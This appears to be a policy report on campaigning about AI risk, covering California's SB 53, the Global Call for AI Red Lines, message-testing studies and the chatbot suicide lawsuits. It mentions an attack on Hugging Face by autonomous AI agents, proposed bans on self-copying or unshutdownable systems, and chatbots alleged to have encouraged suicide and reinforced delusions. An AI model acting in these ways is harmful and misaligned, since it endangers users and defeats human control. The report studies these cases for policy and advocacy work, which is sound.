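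Disclosure laws can be powerful without forbidding anything. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, and local campaigners have used the figures to shame the worst polluters. That worked because anyone could look up a particular factory. SB 53, by contrast, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027, so campaigners will learn how many incidents it reviewed but not which companies had them.

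The statute lets members of the public report incidents. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. An NGO with a good source inside a company could therefore put an incident on record, though it would have no right to an investigation. An earlier draft, described in a separate California State Assembly analysis, would have required outside audits from 2030. Regular audits would have given NGOs independent findings to cite, but the enacted law doesn't require any.

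The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump called it "morally binding". If a company broke its promise to the president, he could choose to overlook it. Campaigners could still quote the promise back at the company, and a regulator might treat a knowingly false promise as deceiving the public, but both could do the same with any press release. SB 53, by contrast, contains duties that an attorney general can enforce.

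Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is a partial fit on this trait, by the cut-offs set out earlier. Misuse fits somewhat better than loss of control because of the ban on biological weapons. No widely accepted rule forbids a company from building or releasing a system because it is too dangerous, whether the danger is misuse or loss of control.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call* is an attempt to create such a rule. It asked governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it.

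A red line here is a specific prohibition on using AI in a certain way or on building systems that behave in a certain way. The *Global Call* gives examples of both, including bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons and on deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Two more examples directly concern loss of control. One would ban systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission, and the other would ban developing systems that people can't immediately shut down once they lose control of them. Others cover mass surveillance, sexual images of children and chatbots that pass themselves off as human.

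The organisers don't endorse any of these in particular and want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording. This has probably made it easier to gather signatures, which by July 2026 had come from more than 300 prominent individuals and 90 organisations. But it also means nobody can yet be accused of crossing a red line. Even the examples leave room for argument. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and OpenAI could say that it had not released the July agents and that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure.

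Many of the organisations on the list work mainly on AI. Some come from other fields, such as Peace Movement Aotearoa, the child protection group ChildSafeNet and Gambia Participates. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Greenpeace are not on it. Many Nobel laureates supported the campaign, but it lacked the gatekeeper organisations whose support had greatly strengthened the campaign against autonomous weapons.

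The public appeal for AI red lines asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, but its organisers planned only to start treaty negotiations by then. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with a data scientist from the civil society group AI4NGO, sets out the steps. Governments might endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, then consult more widely at a UN meeting in Geneva. By the end of the year, a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open negotiations. The treaty would need a list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

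The Delhi summit went badly for this plan. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that 86 countries signed a statement that listed voluntary initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate. Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, said "We totally reject global governance of AI". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who supports red lines, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and hoped governments would build on them with binding ones.

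At the UN meeting in Geneva in July, Guterres asked for worldwide controls on AI. The next meeting is due in May 2027 (dpa-AFX, *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*), after the campaign's deadline.

After the July attack, many more governments wanted to show that they were acting. On 21 September, the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and work towards an international institution, but it contains no prohibition. The institution would bring governments together when a system crossed a capability threshold, but the text does not set the thresholds or say what would happen next. The appeal is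 not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

France produced its own declaration on 9 November, with Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators and build in ways to interrupt their models. The last promise resembles the red line on systems that nobody can shut down, but the developers did not accept a ban on such systems. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions.

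Two weeks later, Guterres and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its organisers planned no negotiated outcome, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. By then, 32 states and the European Commission supported the Norwegian and Finnish appeal, and 17 states and ten developers supported the French one. Guterres proposed an international framework for managing AI risks. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as neither a treaty nor a regulation. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres wants the framework within a year.

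With about five weeks left before the deadline, governments had therefore not agreed on any red lines. A group of ministers could still announce negotiations before the end of December, which would satisfy the *Global Call*'s own plan. The 32 states are the obvious candidates, but so far they have asked for tests, reports and an institution. Telling companies what they may not build would be a considerable step further.

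The organisers cite the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons as proof that willing states can agree on a ban without the largest military powers. Landmine campaigners could accept a treaty without the United States, Russia and China because many countries where mines were in use were ready to sign, so the treaty still saved lives. The companies closest to the frontier of AI are mostly American or Chinese. A ban without those two countries might stigmatise dangerous systems and keep them out of the signatories' markets, but it would not stop the companies most able to build them.

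## Do messages about present harms move people more than warnings of extinction?

Few American voters who think AI is likely to end humanity treat it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the online magazine's own poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

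By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and put AI among their top two issues. That is about one in 14 of those who expected extinction, compared with one in 18 of everyone else. These ratios are rough because The Argument rounded its percentages, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to make little difference to whether a voter cares about AI as an issue.

Some voters may have said "likely" without meaning it as a literal forecast. Voters could also pick only two issues, so someone who fears AI might still have chosen prices and health care. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The poll ended before the July attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether that event made the danger feel less theoretical. If Jain is right, campaigners might do better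 to begin with harms people can already see. Several groups have tested messages to find out whether this works better.

### Ranking 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, here meaning human extinction or something close to it.

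The survey used a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. One answer settles five of the six comparisons between pairs of those messages, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Each person saw each message a little over three times on average, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample.

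**Illustration, with invented numbers.** The simplest MaxDiff score subtracts the number of times people picked a message as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divides by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times, and people picked it as best 1,050 times and as worst 700 times, its score is

(1,050 − 700) / 3,500 = 0.10.

Each question has exactly one best pick and one worst pick, so the totals of each are equal across the 18 messages. Some messages would therefore score below zero and others would rank highest whether people found all 18 gripping or all 18 dull.

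This makes MaxDiff good for choosing among slogans, since nobody can rate everything highly, but it can't show whether the winning slogan would lead anyone to act. Testing that would require showing different messages to different people, keeping a comparison group that saw none, and counting who acted afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues instead asked people what would move them to act, which people don't always predict well.

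Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their exact wording seemed to matter less. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

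Present harms did not consistently rank above future ones. Inequality and mental health, both present concerns, finished in the bottom half. Weapons of mass destruction, one of the main routes to a catastrophe, finished third, with support highest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world events at the time raised that score. Even so, the public may respond better to a campaign about misuse than to one about extinction, although both concern catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

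Three messages are also a very small sample for a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rises to zero. Better messages about existential risk might also have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than how they presented it.

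Their focus groups give another reason not to assume that the ranking predicts action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or make themselves harder to replace. The theme that people found most compelling may therefore lead them to retrain rather than protest.

### Why might people tune out extinction?

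Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. If you put one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after it, the last square holds more than nine quintillion grains. AI warnings often depend on this kind of growth, because they describe systems that help build better systems, which then speed up the work again.

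The third barrier is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and an AI takeover is unlike anything they have experienced. Parents, by contrast, can easily imagine losing a child, and most adults remember feeling alone as teenagers.

All three effects come from research on other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues call applying them to AI "inferential" and say they have no direct experimental evidence for it. They tested which messages people preferred but did not ask why. People may have rejected the extinction messages because they thought extinction unlikely, or because they could not see how a petition would prevent it.

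Some results fit the proposed barriers poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about inequality. In the focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, so death alone does not make people turn away. Messages about children also ranked second among people without children. That looks more like concern for other people's children than self-reference, unless they were thinking of their own childhoods.

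Worldwide Google searches give some evidence of what people do rather than say. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in 2023 after news of a Belgian man's death, in 2024 after news of Setzer's, and in August 2025 after news of Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose during the last jump, though earlier warnings about extinction had barely affected them.

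Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Individual cases may also affect how people see AI in particular, since *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories of individual victims raised concern more than statistics did. But people often search for what is in the news, and Raine's parents were suing OpenAI, so someone who typed "AI regulation" that week may have wanted to understand the lawsuit rather than campaign for a law.

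### A British trial with a real petition

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a larger test that randomised 3,467 British adults and measured their willingness to act after they read about harms from AI. The organisation registered its plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a technology entrepreneur, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

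The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers set the most effective topic to 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it was far less effective than the environment, not that 14 percent of people would act on it.

The petition is stronger evidence than a ranking because signing it is an act, though a small one. But the figure of more than a quarter covers all participants, so it doesn't show that those who read about the environment signed more often than those who read about extinction. Signing a petition that a researcher has just shown you is also easier than finding one yourself.

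The same theme came last in the British and American studies, but different themes came first. Messages about jobs did best in the American study, while in the British one they scored little more than half as much as messages about the environment. The American participants had no messages about the environment to choose from, so it is unclear where they would have ranked them. People in the two countries may also worry differently about job losses.

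The post goes further and argues that warnings about extinction are losing ground. It credits the Seismic Foundation with finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite its survey among polls showing this concern holding steady at around 60 percent. The figures are so far apart that they probably come from different questions, and neither is a good basis for telling campaigners that public concern has collapsed.

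Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, objects to this kind of message testing. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he discusses a large message study by a UK group, which appears to be Social Change Lab's. He credits the newsletter AI Panic for alerting him to it, and Reletter's *AI PANIC* lists an issue on a study called *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?* Ng reports that the extinction message largely failed, while warfare and the environment resonated better. He also says that job losses and harm to children motivate people to act.

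Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that search for whatever message will turn the public against AI. He thinks this leads to bad laws, as exaggerated fear of nuclear power once did.

Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, openly sought $52,750 to find out which messages AI safety campaigners could use. Companies and political parties constantly test their messages too, and a harm is no less real because it tests well. But Ng's criticism would do most damage to human rights groups, which depend on their reputation for accuracy. If one campaigned on data centres' water use because that message had tested well, while mainly worrying about extinction, a critic could damage that reputation just by publishing an internal memo that showed this.

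### Can present concerns prepare people for a warning?

Campaigners can cover several harms in one message. Engagious, an American research firm, tested scripts of this kind on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened, so researchers could see which sentences persuaded them.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends that campaigners start with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then move to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face attack, and then to future catastrophes. It recommends ending with specific policies, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI systems off in a crisis.

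In the first round, in late July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By the second round, in August, more details of the Hugging Face attack had come out, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of it. Many were horrified, and the warning of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like scaremongering.

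The attack had injured nobody, so sympathy for a victim doesn't explain its effect. It showed people that AI agents could do something they had thought happened only in films. This audience found a real event more convincing than AI developers' fears. At least with conservatives, campaigners may therefore find the early links in the loss-of-control chain more useful than the companies' many admissions of danger.

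The evidence for the order is weaker than the evidence for including the attack. Engagious expected beforehand that the script should begin with current concerns, and it reports no comparison with a script that began with catastrophe. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Engagious does not state how many people took part, and focus groups are usually too small to separate the effects of these changes.

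In the first round, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, an organisation that wants mandatory incident reports could ask for them without first persuading people that AI might kill everyone. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular measures than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

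In Britain, Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* combined a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults with five focus groups. Diffusion also tested five policy messages using dials. It reports that the strongest messages named who was responsible, the choice they were making, what was at stake and what should be done. A message about extinction can include all of these elements if it names a company and a demand, and a message about job losses can lack them.

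Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

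In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained higher throughout. An NGO that already campaigns against biased hiring software could therefore also warn about catastrophe without making the public care less about the bias, though it would need staff time for both.

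A campaign that starts with chatbots and hopes to build concern about catastrophe needs evidence that worrying about present harms makes people more worried about future ones, or at least more willing to listen. The conservatives in Engagious' groups may have shifted this way, but the attack seemed to be what persuaded them, and they heard about jobs and children in both rounds.

### Direct warnings can persuade

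In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, responded to questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13.

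*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 people gave to a survey before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad bands and the median moved up by one band.

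Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. An hour of argument can evidently persuade some people who are new to the subject, which is some evidence against the idea that most of the public can't engage with a message about death.

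These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about the end of the world, though, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt pressure to give higher numbers.

*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study with a broader audience, found a similar effect. In its surveys in the United States and the Netherlands, items from the mass media made people more aware of the risk. Neither study addresses the gap in The Argument's poll between thinking extinction is likely and treating it as a priority. A quarter of American voters already think it is likely and still put other issues first, so raising everyone's estimate might only enlarge that group.

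People may also be more receptive to extinction warnings now than when researchers ran most of these tests. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans. More than 100 million accounts on X saw the warning, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz reacted to it. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that politicians could now discuss extinction openly. Seeing a post is a much weaker response than signing a petition, but the senators' reaction was a change, since senators had mostly ignored earlier warnings.

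Fortune contrasts Coxon's reception with that of Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google with a similar warning in May 2023. Data centres were not yet a political issue then, and Hinton had no backlash against AI to draw on. If that explains the difference, present grievances helped Coxon's warning spread, even though Coxon did not have to begin with them.

### Who ran the tests, and why

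Most of this research comes from people who want to use the answer.

| Research | Who ran it | What they wanted from it |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument's poll | An online magazine | Journalism, with the full results for paying subscribers |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Staff of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations | Public pressure for AI regulation |
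| The British petition trial | Social Change Lab | Evidence that AI safety campaigners could use |
| Engagious | A research firm that names no client | A script that wins support for AI safety rules |
| Diffusion | Diffusion, with the Minderoo Foundation | Language that works across British voter groups |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Political scientists at the University of Zurich | An answer to an academic dispute |
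| Kestin and Soares | The event's moderator and its speaker | Evidence on whether such events change minds |
| Blue Rose Research's poll | A firm that tests messages for Democrats | Messages that raise support for Democrats |

Trippenbach and colleagues had a reason to want a message other than extinction to work, because they propose building a public movement on one. That doesn't make their findings wrong. They take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

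The dispute over Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from March 2026, shows how much can depend on wording. Blue Rose ranked 39 issues by their importance to Americans, and AI came only 29th but had risen more than any other in the past year. Blue Rose also found that 69 percent thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and that 79 percent worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses. Fewer people, 56 percent, worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, which is another sign that people don't need a personal stake to be concerned.

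*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually argues against tighter rules for technology companies, calls the deck a Democratic messaging document. The last slide supports this, since it measures videos by how much they increase support for Democrats. ITIF also objects to a question that made people choose between helping workers at the expense of technology companies' profits and letting those companies profit while eliminating jobs. This is fair, because many people would like both new technology and help for workers. ITIF also says there is no credible basis for the claim, made in a sample advertisement in the deck, that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years.

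ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It accuses Blue Rose of priming people with talk of a "rigged" economy, but Blue Rose asked about a rigged system in a December 2025 survey and about AI and workers in a separate survey the following March. ITIF also accuses it of burying the finding that 44 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI's future development and 41 percent pessimistic. ITIF does not mention that, on the same slide, only 18 percent were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39 percent pessimistic. A small change in the question cut the share of optimists by more than half, so anyone planning a campaign should probably consult more than one poll.

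### NGO officials were not in the sample

All of these studies sampled the public, or a self-selected part of it. They can help an organisation that has already decided to campaign on AI, but none sampled the people who make that decision. A programme director at Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International also has to weigh her organisation's evidence, remit and partners.

Public opinion still affects her indirectly, because an organisation that depends on members' donations has to consider what they care about. Evidence that parents respond to messages about chatbots might help her argue for a campaign. But she may react quite differently from the public. She has more than an hour to consider the argument for catastrophic risk, which might make her easier to persuade than a voter who sees one sentence about it. Or she may have spent years rejecting proposals that rest on forecasts, which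 might make her harder to persuade.

Researchers could test this by writing two briefings, one about deaths linked to chatbots and one about catastrophe, sending one at random to each official who chooses campaigns, and counting how many in each group agreed to meet. But there are few gatekeeper organisations, so the sample would be small. If 40 officials took part, split evenly, and ten in one group but five in the other agreed to meet, chance could easily explain the difference. Long interviews, like the focus groups that Carpenter and her colleagues held in 2009, would probably reveal more.

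## What happened when AI safety groups campaigned on present harms?

Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024, at 14, after months of compulsive conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. Adam Raine killed himself in April 2025, at 16. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and soon told it about his suicidal thoughts. Both families sued. Catastrophic risk lacks named, vulnerable victims like these boys, and some groups that mainly fear a catastrophe have since campaigned alongside bereaved parents. The record of those campaigns, unlike a message test, can show which organisations would join them.

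### What the courts have decided

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, says that her son confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that it encouraged him to act on them, the journalist Cecilia Kang reports. Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the app, in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed her main claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether the law would then offer her a remedy, so Conway made no finding about why Setzer died.

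The companies argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University, though she let Character Technologies defend its users' right to receive them. Her order treats the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She dismissed one claim, that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Futurism. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment has long barred similar claims against other media, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's analysis of the question cursory.

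Google and Character.AI later settled with Garcia and other parents for undisclosed terms, so no jury ever considered whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which holds even a careful manufacturer responsible for a defective product (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT gave detailed suicide instructions to a minor and that OpenAI failed to warn parents about known dangers. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports the company's reply that Raine had broken its terms of service, that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11, and that by his own account people he turned to for help had ignored him. The company also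 said that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting his conversations selectively, but the logs it cites are under seal, so outsiders can't check this.

The case is still a long way from a verdict. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists it among the lawsuits the court agreed to coordinate. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that there were 12 of them in February, and that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge took over. Six months later, the new judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

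Not all of these cases concern deaths, and most of the people who died were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that discusses eight of them. Five allege wrongful death, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, and others allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions. A related suit in federal court concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT told him that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a judge let that suit continue alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that both suits could run at once, and none of these rulings finds that a chatbot caused a death.

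In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively promised safety, especially to parents, while its products did harm. Deception may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can try to show that the company misled parents without showing why a particular child died.

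The eight suits are mainly about children, but they also cite OpenAI's admissions about the July attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. The states could include the attack without arguing that a catastrophe was likely, because a company that calls its products trustworthy can mislead people about agents as well as chatbots.

### How the deaths score on the four traits

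| Trait | Chatbot deaths | Frontier AI catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm to identifiable vulnerable people | Good | Poor |
| Short causal chain | Partial | Poor |
| Clear culprit | Good for children, partial for some adults | Partial |
| Existing legal frame | Good | Partial |

A campaigner can tell the story in two steps: a company released a chatbot that encouraged a boy's suicidal thoughts, and the boy killed himself. But courts, and anyone else trying to be fair, have to ask whether he would have lived if he had never used it. Suicide usually has several causes, and someone may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, so a disturbing conversation before a death doesn't show that the conversation led to it.

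Adding up cases also doesn't show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users, or more than a million people, had conversations that suggested suicidal thoughts or plans. Some of them would have died even if chatbots had never existed, and some may be alive because a chatbot told them to call a helpline. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots.

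Some families have stronger evidence than others. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His parents say he had no history of mental health problems, which would rule out the defence OpenAI used in the Raine case. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to the family, police identified long, personalised philosophical discussions with the chatbot as a contributing factor, which leaves room for other factors. The causal chain scores "partial" because every event in it has happened, but the link between the conversation and the death is still disputed.

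The culprit is easier to identify for present harms than for frontier risk. OpenAI blames Raine's misuse, but it designed the chatbot and could change it, and after his parents sued, it stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. A company also loses a lot of sympathy when it blames a dead 16-year-old for breaking its terms of service. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing". OpenAI has a better argument in a case like Soelberg's, where an adult killed someone else.

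The families can also sue under established law, so courts can hear their claims without a new legal principle. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes these suits as traditional product liability applied to a new technology. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the families, argues in its *Case Update* that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was a defective product. In four of the eight cases that the motion discusses, the plaintiffs also argue negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as carelessness in itself. The First Amendment could still defeat some of these claims.

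### Parents who had already fought social media

Around early 2024, Garcia told her story on a video call with other grieving parents. Most of them had lost children too, but they blamed social media. One of them, Julianna Arnold, said her 17-year-old daughter died in 2022 after a man she had met through Instagram supplied her with fentanyl. Arnold told Kang that Garcia's story convinced the parents that AI was "our issue, too".

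These parents had already lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate overwhelmingly but failed in the House. At a Senate hearing in 2024, more than a dozen of them held up photographs of their dead children, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stood up and apologised to them. In early 2025 Arnold and nine other families founded Parents Rise to work on state laws too.

She and Garcia first met in person that September, when Garcia and Raine's parents testified to a Senate subcommittee. In her written statement, Garcia (2025) criticized chatbots' design, including a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Parents who had complained for years about how Instagram's features affect teenagers could easily take up that argument.

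This is issue adoption, and it happened quickly because the new problem resembled the old one. The victims were again teenagers and the accused were technology companies, and the parents could take the same demands to the same senators. Arnold described chatbots and social media as "same problems, just called a different technology". Environmental groups had a similar advantage when they took up climate change.

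Conservative organisations adopted the issue too. In 2026, the Alliance for a Better Future launched with a video of parents testifying to Congress about chatbots and planned to spend at least $10 million that year. Fox News reports that the alliance's policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. All three existed long before chatbots. The alliance presents itself as a defender of children, workers and creators, not as a group worried about extinction.

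The parents have had less success in Congress than with the companies. Character.AI introduced age restrictions, and states passed many AI laws in 2025, some on companion chatbots. In December, parents went to Washington to protest against an effort to block all state regulation of AI, but when they visited the office of the Senate majority leader, John Thune, his staff would not say whether he supported them. The effort would have threatened laws on catastrophic risk as well as laws on chatbots, so parents and AI safety groups had a shared reason to oppose it before they signed anything together.

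### Protect What's Human

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from what it calls extreme large-scale risks. In late 2025 it gathered signatures from hundreds of prominent people for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. By March the campaign was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

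The advertisements sound quite different from the petition. Combs describes two of them in *'Protect what's human'*. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with friends, teachers and first dates, then says that machines can't raise children. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with "regulate AI". Neither script, as Combs describes it, mentions extinction or superintelligence. Garcia endorsed the campaign and took a prominent role in it.

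"Regulate AI" is a broad request. A viewer who writes to her senator might ask for age limits on chatbots, a ban on superintelligence or protection of her job. This breadth probably helps the campaign reach people, but it also means FLI can't count everyone it persuades as a supporter of its main cause. FLI's website openly describes its mission in terms of extreme risks, which partly answers Andrew Ng's complaint about groups that look for whatever message turns people against AI.

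FLI soon gained a role in child safety. In March, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting AI harms, both aimed at companion chatbots. This was unusual access to a state government for an organisation with about 35 staff and a reputation for worrying about global catastrophe, but it was for work on present harms. Florida sued OpenAI three months later, though the timing alone doesn't show that FLI played a part.

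The budget is large for a non-profit but small for American politics. Kang reports that AI companies and their executives have put hundreds of millions of dollars into political groups that support industry-friendly candidates.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI also helped bring together a coalition that met in New Orleans in January 2026 and published a declaration on 4 March. FLI's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters from several political camps. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the main American labour federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders, the consumer group Public Citizen and Parents Rise. ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against superintelligence, joined them. By November, 313 organisations and more than 900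 individuals had signed.

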